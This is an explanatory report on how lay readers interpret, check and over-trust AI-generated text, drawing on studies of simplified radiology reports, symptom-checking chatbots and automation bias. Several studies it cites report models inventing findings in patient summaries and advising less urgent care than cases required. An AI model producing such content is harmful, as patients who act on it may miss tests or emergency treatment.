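# Making AI-generated text understandable to its readers: fixed output formats, stated uncertainty and over-trust

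## What makes AI-generated text interpretable to its reader?

People without expert training increasingly read text generated by language models and act on it. For example, they ask a model what a contract clause or a hospital letter means. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) names healthcare, education and personal life as areas where people already trust models with consequential decisions. Many of these readers cannot judge the content from their own knowledge, so developers try to help them through the form of the text. They may use the same headings in the same order every time, or add a statement of how uncertain the answer is and what it omits.

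Whether AI-generated text is "interpretable" depends on what the word means. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as engineers often do, to mean an understanding of how a model works inside. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) defines interpretation as a person's ability to make sense of an output well enough to make a decision, and explanation as a description of the mechanism behind the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, where interpretability concerns output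 that people can use to make a meaningful decision.

Broniatowski also describes a medical system that estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. Explaining that advice means listing the symptoms, the weight the model gives to each, and the sum. Interpreting it means saying that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, could cause side effects, and could harm other people if used needlessly. A programmer looking for a fault needs the list of weights, but most patients would find it useless. Broniatowski therefore insists that designers ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" A nurse may understand a sentence that her patient does not, and a sentence they both understand can still be wrong.

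### From the model's words to the reader's decision

An invented case will serve to fix the terms. A patient has had a CT scan of the chest. The radiologist's report describes a small spot on the lung and recommends a repeat scan. The patient pastes the report into an AI service, which returns a summary with five fields:

- Main finding: a 6-millimetre spot in the right lung.
- What it means: most spots of this size are harmless, but a few grow.
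- How sure: high.
- What was not checked: the scan images and any earlier scans.
- What to do next: have a repeat scan in 6 to 12 months.

The model writes the text, the format shapes it, and the patient interprets it, checks it or does not, and then acts. Any of these five steps can go wrong, and a remedy for one may not help with the next.

The format in this case comes from an output schema, a fixed list of the fields the model must fill in and the types or values permitted in each. For instance, the "how sure" field might permit only "high", "medium", "low" and "insufficient evidence". A developer can ask the model to follow the schema or enforce it through constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format at each step of generation. The model can then enter only one of the four permitted values under "how sure". "Insufficient evidence" is an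 escape value, which lets the model leave a field unanswered. Without it, the model must choose "high", "medium" or "low" even when the report provides no basis for choosing.

One patient who reads "Most spots of this size are harmless" in a summary of a radiologist's report may think that *this* spot is harmless, while another may think that the doctors suspect cancer. A comprehension test can reveal such misreadings by having patients answer questions about the text after they read it, such as "Could this spot still turn out to be serious?" A patient who passes has understood what the summary says, but the summary may still not match the radiologist's report.

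Verifying an answer means checking it against evidence outside the answer. A patient reading an AI summary of a radiology report could look for the radiologist's recommendation in the original report, or phone the clinic. Rereading the summary or its "how sure" field is not verification, because the same model produced both in the same answer. A patient who agrees with a correct summary without checking it has reached the right decision partly by luck. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measures whether people agree with a model separately from whether they search the web or open links.

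### Warnings that vary and warnings that do not

The "how sure" field is an uncertainty statement, meaning words, a number or a mark that shows how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues distinguish between a single score for a whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. In the lung summary, one "high" for the entire page would hide the possibility that the size of the spot is reliable but the date of the next scan is a guess.

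A disclaimer is a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", that does not vary with the answer. It may be true, but because it appears under correct and faulty summaries alike, it does not help the patient tell which kind they are reading. A "what was not checked" field gives the patient information about a specific summary if it lists the earlier scans that the model did not process. If the developer uses the same wording in every report, the field is only a disclaimer with a more specific heading.

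An uncertainty statement helps readers only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. Of a hundred summaries that a well-calibrated model marks "90 percent sure", about ninety are correct. If a model marks every output "high", the label reassures readers but, like a blanket disclaimer, doesn't help them tell which outputs are more likely to be right.

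### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Trust and reliance are different, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Trust is how far a reader believes the text or the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the text. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask readers about trust.

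Trust and reliance often occur together, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that either can occur alone. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust an adviser in general but decide that the adviser is wrong this time. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, which has little to do with belief. The patient with the lung summary might doubt AI on principle and follow it anyway because the clinic does not answer the phone. A questionnaire about trust would miss that, so Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, warn against treating trust ratings as evidence of how well people use advice.

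Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the answer is correct and how the reader responds to it. For example, a correct summary might pass on the recommendation for a repeat scan, while a faulty one might tell the patient that no follow-up is needed.

| | Reader accepts the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** ("have a repeat scan") | Correct acceptance: the patient books the scan | Under-reliance: the patient skips a scan that the radiologist wanted |
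| **Answer is wrong** ("no follow-up necessary") | Over-reliance: the patient skips a scan that the radiologist wanted | Correct rejection: the patient books the scan anyway |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the same four cells correct adherence, detrimental overriding, detrimental adherence and corrective overriding. Over-reliance gets most of the attention. One of its causes is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own attention and judgement. In this example, however, detrimental adherence and detrimental overriding both lead to the same missed scan.

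Text fits the table less neatly than a yes-or-no prediction does. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model's output can be partly correct. The lung summary, for example, might describe the spot accurately but get the follow-up wrong, and a patient who accepted it would then belong in two cells. It is more sensible to apply the table to the single claim the reader acts on, which here is the entry under "what to do next". The rows are also hard to fill in when a question has no settled answer, as with much personal advice. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers developed these measures mostly for classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, and that generated text may need different ones.

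### Two measures of how well readers use advice

The table has a blind spot. A patient who skips the scan after reading a faulty summary lands in the over-reliance cell, even if that patient had already decided to skip it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record what people think before they see the advice. Each person makes a decision, receives the AI's advice, and decides again. From this sequence come two ratios:

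- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the reader started wrong and received correct advice, the share in which the reader switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the reader started right and received wrong advice, the share in which the reader resisted it.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. They exclude cases in which the advice confirms the reader's first decision. If a patient already thinks they need a repeat scan, reads a summary that recommends one and books it, nobody can tell whether they relied on the summary or on their own judgement. If the patient instead abandons an answer that the summary had confirmed, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

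Suppose 40 patients are given the same radiologist's report, which calls for a repeat scan. Each first says whether a scan is necessary, and half get it right. Then 20 patients receive a correct summary and 20 receive a faulty one, with each group containing ten patients who were initially right and ten who were wrong. The even split between correct and faulty summaries keeps the arithmetic simple and isn't meant to be realistic. Of the ten patients who were initially wrong and received the correct summary, eight change their answer, so RAIR is 8/10, or 80 percent. Of the ten who were initially right and received the faulty summary, two keep their answer, so RSR is 2/10, or 20 percent.

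A high RAIR has to be read together with the RSR. When the summary contradicted these patients, eight in ten gave way whether it was right or wrong, which gives an RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.2. They showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. The two scores add up to 1 for any reader who defers equally often to right and wrong advice. A reader who always defers scores 1 and 0, and one who never does scores 0 and 1. A sum above 1 means that correct advice changes readers' minds more often than wrong advice does.

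The pair works less well for texts of this kind because it requires readers to have an opinion before they read. Many patients have none about a lung spot until they read the summary, and asking them to commit to one beforehand may make them read more critically than they would at home. The plain two-by-two table remains the better fit for readers who start with no view.

### What a safeguard has to change

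Suppose the service adds a safeguard for the same 40 patients. It could be a stern warning on every summary, which makes people more hesitant across the board. Or it could be a mark that appears more often on faulty summaries than on correct ones. With invented results, and assuming that patients whom the summary confirms stay with their first answer, the outcomes might be:

| | Correct summaries accepted (of 20) | Faulty summaries accepted (of 20) | RAIR | RSR | Patients who decide correctly (of 40) |
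|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18 | 18 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| Same warning on every summary | 15 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Mark that tracks errors | 17 | 13 | 70% | 70% | 24 |

The uniform warning reduces over-reliance, with acceptances of faulty summaries falling from 18 to 15 and RSR more than doubling. But it also reduces correct acceptances by three, so the number of patients who decide correctly does not change. The mark that tracks errors leads to one fewer correct acceptance and five fewer wrong ones. It also meets Schemmer and colleagues' test for appropriate reliance, which requires a person with advice to do better than either the person or the AI alone. In this example, the patients alone and the AI alone would each be right half the time, while patients with the mark are right 60 percent of the time.

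The uniform warning looks even worse when most summaries are correct. If 80 of 100 summaries are correct and the acceptance rates stay the same, patients without a safeguard accept 72 correct summaries and 18 faulty ones. With the uniform warning, they accept 60 and 15. One in five of the summaries they act on is faulty in both cases. The warning stops them from accepting 3 faulty summaries but also leads them to reject 12 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty summary does more than four times the harm of rejecting a correct one. If it does, withdrawing the summaries altogether would be better still, because patients would lose the remaining correct and faulty summaries in the same four-to-one ratio.

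A safeguard against over-trust has to lower acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats difficulty in telling situations apart as a separate source of loss. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise separates encouraging people to rely on advice from helping them rely on it appropriately.

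Lay readers may struggle to tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues divide an AI's errors into systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise, and random ones, which show no pattern. If every error were random, judging case by case would be futile, and a person would do best to follow the AI always if it outperforms them on average, and never if it doesn't. To someone who has never read a radiology report, even a systematic error can look random. That patient needs a signal that varies with the quality of the answer, or else has to check the radiologist's report. Mishra and colleagues want cues that change from case to case because they would provide such a signal. A disclaimer cannot provide it, but could still help if it leads the patient to open the report.

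## How can one tell whether a text is clear enough for a given reader?

A safeguard helps only readers who can follow the text it comes with. Under ISO 24495-1 (2023), the international standard for plain language, a text is clear enough if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find, and use it. The patient with the lung summary should be able to find the advice about a repeat scan, understand that the spot is probably harmless but still needs watching, and book the scan.

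Watching readers do all this takes time and money, so developers often instead run the text through a readability formula, score it against a checklist, or ask readers how clear it seemed. These methods are useful, but a text can do well on any of them and still mislead the patient.

### Readability formulas

A readability formula uses features a computer can count to estimate how hard a text is to read. One of the most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid and colleagues devised for the US Navy in 1975. Its score corresponds roughly to a year of US schooling, so a text at grade 8 should suit a reader of 13 or 14.

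Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Longer sentences raise the grade, and so do longer words. In the lung case, the radiologist might have written:

> Recommend repeat computed tomography in six to twelve months to evaluate interval growth of the pulmonary nodule.

This sentence has 17 words and 34 syllables, or two syllables per word. Its grade is 0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 14.6, which is university level. An AI summary might put it this way:

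> You need a new scan in six to twelve months to see if the spot has grown.

This version also has 17 words, but each has only one syllable. Its grade is 0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = 2.8, about right for a child of eight. Now suppose the model gets one word wrong:

> You need no new scan in six to twelve months to see if the spot has grown.

The word and syllable counts are the same, so the grade is still 2.8, although the sentence now reverses the radiologist's advice. Short words can also be obscure. "The scan shows ground glass" has five one-syllable words and a grade of −1.8, which is below the first year of school. Few patients would know that "ground glass" is a radiologist's term for a hazy patch in the lung.

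A high readability grade is still a useful warning that a text may be too hard. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies in which language models rewrote radiology reports for patients. For CT reports, the average grade fell from 13.4 to 7.3. That drop probably does make the reports easier, since long medical words are often unfamiliar, but it may not be enough. The rewritten reports suited readers aged 11 to 13, while Alabed and colleagues put the average reading age in the UK at about nine.

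They also warn against relying on the scores. Radiology reports are full of abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation, so software has difficulty detecting where sentences end, and different tools give different counts. The rewritten reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions and analogies. The formula doesn't account for total length, so a summary's grade can improve even as the summary becomes tiring to read.

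### Expert checklists

A checklist covers things that a readability formula leaves out, such as whether the text has a clear purpose or tells readers what to do. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has 24 items in its version for printed material. Seventeen concern how understandable the material is, for example whether it uses everyday language and informative headings. The other seven concern whether readers can act on it, for example whether it names at least one action and breaks that action into steps. A rater agrees or disagrees with each item that applies, and the score is the percentage of agreements.

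The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a similar tool, the Clear Communication Index, with 20 scored items and a pass mark of 90 out of 100. For one item, which is especially relevant to AI-generated text, raters check whether the material explains what the experts know and do not know. The "what was not checked" field in the lung summary would help it meet this criterion.

The five-field layout would probably score well on both tools because it has short sections, clear headings and an explicit next step. But a summary that advised a repeat scan in six to twelve *years* would score just as well, because its next step is also clear. Neither checklist includes comparing the summary with the radiologist's report, so someone has to do that separately.

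Another difficulty is that the person filling in the form is usually a professional, who must guess what a layperson will find hard. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more complete and accurate. Ten laypeople, mostly Europeans in their twenties, are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to let clinicians alone decide what patients will find clear.

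### Readers' own ratings

The obvious way to tell is to ask the readers. Most research on simplified medical text does this, usually with a scale from 1 to 5. In Alabed and colleagues' meta-analysis, patients and other laypeople rated their own understanding of the original radiology reports at 2.16 on average, and of versions rewritten by language models at 4.04. In the ten studies where readers rated both kinds, the average difference was 2.00 points, which is very large for a five-point scale.

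Clinicians rated the rewritten reports at 4.45 for accuracy, but gave lower ratings for being comfortable sending them to patients (3.93) and for agreeing that they had no potential for harm (3.79). Their caution seems reasonable, since 7.2 percent of the rewritten reports across 13 studies contained an error, such as a wrong, missing or invented finding. In the two studies that counted clinically significant errors, the rate was 0.9 percent. The two rates come from different sets of studies, so we can't conclude that one error in eight is serious.

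At a rate of 0.9 percent, a hospital that sent out 10,000 summaries would give about 90 patients a clinically significant error. The ratings would not identify those patients, because someone who reads "you need no new scan" finds the sentence clear and might well give it a 5. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* shows that lay ratings may reveal little about quality. Physicians' scores clearly separated the chatbots, while laypeople gave them all similarly favourable ratings.

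These error rates will not hold for current systems. The studies date from 2022 to 2025, and 35 of the 38 used OpenAI's GPT models. Clinicians rated GPT-4 well above the older GPT-3.5 for accuracy (4.77 against 4.09), so newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But better models do not make readers' ratings of their own understanding more reliable, because, as Alabed and colleagues note, a reader's sense of having understood does not always match actual understanding.

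Even a carefully run ratings study has this weakness. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting room either a conventional brain-scan report or a version simplified by GPT-4o and checked by two radiologists. Nobody told the participants that AI was involved, so their attitudes to AI could not affect the scores. Participants rated the clarity and structure of the simplified version at 4.00, against 2.17 for the original.

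The simplified report also scored better on a scale called "tone and trust", at 4.03 against 2.83. One of the scale's three items asked how uncertain readers felt after reading, and less uncertainty counted as better. But the report described a mass that looked like a meningioma, a usually benign tumour, and a scan alone does not always settle such a diagnosis, so some uncertainty was appropriate. A text scores better on a scale like this if it removes doubt, whether or not the doubt was justified, so the scale is a poor way to judge text that is supposed to convey its own limits.

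### Comprehension tests

Comprehension tests, unlike ratings, have right and wrong answers. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used both in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, so the two methods can be compared. They had ChatGPT 4.0 rewrite five German medical documents for a reading age of 11 or 12, then recruited 576 people without medical training at a hospital clinic in Mainz. Each person read the original or simplified version of one document, rated it, and answered multiple-choice questions about its content.

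Readers of the simplified versions answered 82.2 percent of the questions correctly, against 62.2 percent for readers of the originals. The gain varied considerably between documents:

| Document | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
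| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Readers rated the simplified pathology report much easier to understand than the original, as they did with the other four documents, so a hospital that relied on ratings would have approved it. Yet they still got almost four in ten questions wrong, and the improvement in scores over the original was small enough to be due to chance.

A readability formula would have been wrong in the other direction. The simplified texts averaged 48.4 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and 30 to 50 conventionally counts as difficult. Yet for four of the five documents, readers of the simplified version understood far more than readers of the original.

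The 20-point gain is good evidence that simplification can improve real understanding, though the conditions were favourable. Stephan and colleagues generated ten versions of each document, checked them against a list of the original's contents, and picked a complete one. A patient who pastes a report into a chatbot gets a single version that nobody has checked. The study also used only one document of each type, and only 439 people finished the comprehension questions, although the dropout rate was similar for both versions.

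The tester has to take the correct answers from the source document. If the questions for the lung patient were based on a faulty summary, a patient who answered "no new scan" would get full marks for repeating its error. The questions also differ in importance. A patient who can name the lung, the size of the spot and the type of scan, but believes the next scan is due in six years, scores three out of four but is in danger. An average such as 82.2 percent is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one knows which questions people missed. Alabed and colleagues suggest going beyond recall, for example by asking readers to summarise the text or draw an inference from it. Stephan and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss deeper understanding and what people remember later.

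### Whether readers take the right action

The last part of the ISO test is whether readers can use the information, and the evidence on this is more discouraging. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study from the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read short descriptions of an illness as if they had it themselves, then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

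When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

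In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69 percent of conversations, averaged across the three models, because people often left out details that mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, many people left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that people listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

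The models' answers also contributed to the confusion. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

A comprehension test on a fixed text would miss the trouble people have describing their symptoms, but a study of their decisions can detect it. A patient who pastes in a complete radiology report avoids that trouble, because the report already contains the important facts. They still have to pick out the part of the answer that matters and act on it.

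Such a study also has to distinguish between kinds of mistake. As *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out, advice that is too relaxed can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that is too cautious mainly adds to the demand for care. Bean and colleagues found that all four groups tended to underestimate how serious their condition was, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

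Bean and colleagues collected the Oxford data between August and October 2024, and the systems people use in late 2026 are several generations newer. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that the gains will necessarily reach users. In their data, a model sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the same topic.

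No one appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and members of the public. Newer studies have tended to test the models alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and the most consistent ones, although all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the case required. Such tests don't measure the gap found in the Oxford study between what a model could do alone and what people achieved with it.

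Some evidence from patients is more encouraging. Cheng (2026), in the medical news outlet *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues followed patients who used an AI symptom-assessment platform. The platform reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate decisions about seeking care, so real users do not always get poor results. But a dedicated symptom checker may guide its users in ways that a general chatbot does not, so the finding does not answer the question about chatbots.

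Readers' actions are also imperfect evidence that they understood a text. A patient who completely misread a summary may still book the right scan because a relative insisted on it. Evaluating a text therefore requires recording both what readers understood and what they did.

### Clear to whom?

So far the reader has been a patient, but other people also read AI-generated summaries, for other decisions. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around an AI system by role. Creators build the system, and operators interact with it directly. Executors make decisions based on its output, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners investigate or audit it.

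In a hospital, these roles usually fall to different people. A nurse might operate the system, a doctor might make the decision, and the patient would be the decision-subject. A patient who pastes a report into a chatbot at home takes on all three roles, with no professional there to notice a mistake. A text that works well in the hospital may therefore fail at home.

One can turn the roles into tests by asking what each reader must be able to do. For the lung summary, the list might look like this:

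| Reader | Decision to make | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether and when to have another scan | Can they say when the scan is due, and why, in their own words? |
| Clinician | Whether the advice fits this patient | Can they quickly compare the size of the spot and the scan date with the original report? |
| Health official | Whether to offer the service across a region | Can they tell how often the summaries are wrong, and for which patients? |
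| Auditor | Whether the service was at fault in a disputed case | Can they trace each statement to a line in the report and identify the model version? |

A single text is unlikely to pass all four tests. The auditor needs details to trace, but including them would make it hard for the patient to find the scan date.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that a person's role is too crude a guide to what they know. They distinguish between formal knowledge (from study), instrumental knowledge (from practice) and personal knowledge (from lived experience). Each kind may concern machine learning, the subject matter, or the setting where people use the system. A patient who has had follow-up scans for ten years may know the routine better than the official who commissions the service, despite having no medical training. The term "non-expert" therefore covers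 people who need quite different texts.

This affects how far one can trust the studies of simplified reports. Alabed and colleagues found that patients in those studies tended to be younger, more educated and English-speaking. Stephan and colleagues did not record education, so scores among people who read poorly could be much lower than the 82.2 percent they reported. Horr and colleagues, whose participants had an average age of 64, found no sign that the benefit depended on age or a university degree, but with only 50 people per group, they could easily have missed such a difference.

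### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act also ties clarity to a particular reader. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital or a benefits office, and is usually not the patient. Providers must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits.

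Article 14 requires such a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of.

Neither article sets a reading level, calls for a comprehension test, or requires that a patient understand a summary. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and a general chatbot that is given a radiology report would probably not count as a high-risk system.

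Nor do the two articles apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now take effect in two steps:

- From 2 December 2027, they cover the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits and the triage of emergency patients.
- From 2 August 2028, they cover AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, listed in Annex I, which include many medical devices.

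Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard that defines "transparent enough" or explains how to measure it.

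### Can simulated readers replace people?

Testing with people is slow, and a developer who changes the model or layout every few weeks would have to repeat it each time. One shortcut is to have a language model simulate the reader. In the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the same descriptions of illness, and let it consult the same three models.

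The simulated patients did much better than the real ones. They named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right action in 57.3 percent, whereas people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions had no relationship, so the simulation did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard. One likely reason is that a model told to have no medical knowledge still has it, and so mentions the symptoms that matter.

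Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied reliance instead. In October 2026 they tried to reproduce part of Rel-A.I., an experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the full answer or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to several open models and compared the models' choices with the people's in 15 conditions.

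Some of the smaller models behaved almost the same in every condition. One looked up the answer every time. Another, Phi-3.5-mini, accepted at least 66 percent of the answers in every condition, including five in which fewer than 15 percent of people did. In a separate test with larger models, Mistral Small came closest to the human acceptance rates, differing from them by 22.5 percentage points on average. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat with 50 new people would differ from the original human rates by about 2.5 points.

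A developer might only want to know where people rely on AI more, for instance on questions about mathematics or about law, and not need the exact rates. The simulated readers were little help with that either. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. Giving the models varied personalities did not solve this. For Phi-3.5-mini, it cut the average gap between the model's overall acceptance rates and the human ones from 37.8 points to 20.0, but it made the errors about differences between subjects larger.

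The largest model Wang and Hu tested had 72 billion parameters, and they tested none of the leading commercial models. Their human data are also limited, with 50 people and no record of individual choices. A stronger model might imitate readers better, but a developer would have to check it against real readers before relying on it, and check again for a different kind of text or decision.

Simulated readers may still be useful for finding serious faults early. If a capable model cannot find the date of the next scan in a summary, most patients will not find it either. The developer has to test the summary with patients even if the model finds the date, because a model can easily follow sentences that many patients would not understand.

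## How much do people over-trust AI-generated text?

Readers may understand an AI-generated summary and still trust it too much. Researchers were studying over-trust of automation in aircraft cockpits and control rooms decades before people used chatbots to summarize documents, and many of the terms people now apply to language models come from that work.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were taking over tasks such as navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of these aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them.

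*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two errors that can result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The lung patient would make a commission error by skipping the scan because the summary said "no follow-up necessary". It would be an omission error if the patient never asked about a second finding, such as a swollen lymph node, because the summary left it out.

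Skitka measured both errors with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and press the right button for each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

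Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. If people kept reacting the same way, such an aid would have to fail on more than about one event in five to do more harm than good.

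Skitka's students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. This gap fits Lee and See's 2004 model of trust, which *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies to language models. In the model, trust that exceeds a system's abilities is overtrust, trust that falls short of them is undertrust, and trust that matches them is calibrated. By their own estimates, the students undertrusted the aid, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

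In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, because people doing several tasks at once tend to stop monitoring the one a machine seems to be handling.

### When the advice is fluent prose

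In Skitka's simulator, the accurate gauges were on the same screen as the faulty aid, so checking took only a glance. To check an AI summary, a patient has to open the radiologist's report and may not be able to follow it. Unlike a warning light, the summary can also give reasons for its advice, and a chatbot will supply more on request. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) that a wrong answer can be as fluent, confident and coherent as a right one, so the wording offers readers few clues about accuracy.

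*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that language models make automation bias worse but identifies no study that tested this directly.

The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues misled radiologists without using any prose. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and for each one they saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

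A category given without an explanation can therefore mislead specialists badly. To find out how much fluent writing adds to this effect, researchers would have to give one group only the wrong category and another group the same category with a well-written justification.

### Physicians and deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who should have been hard to mislead, because they had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references, but did not have to use the AI.

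In the trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), half the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing the best diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

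| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. Three of the six cases in the second group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since only about 70 percent in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

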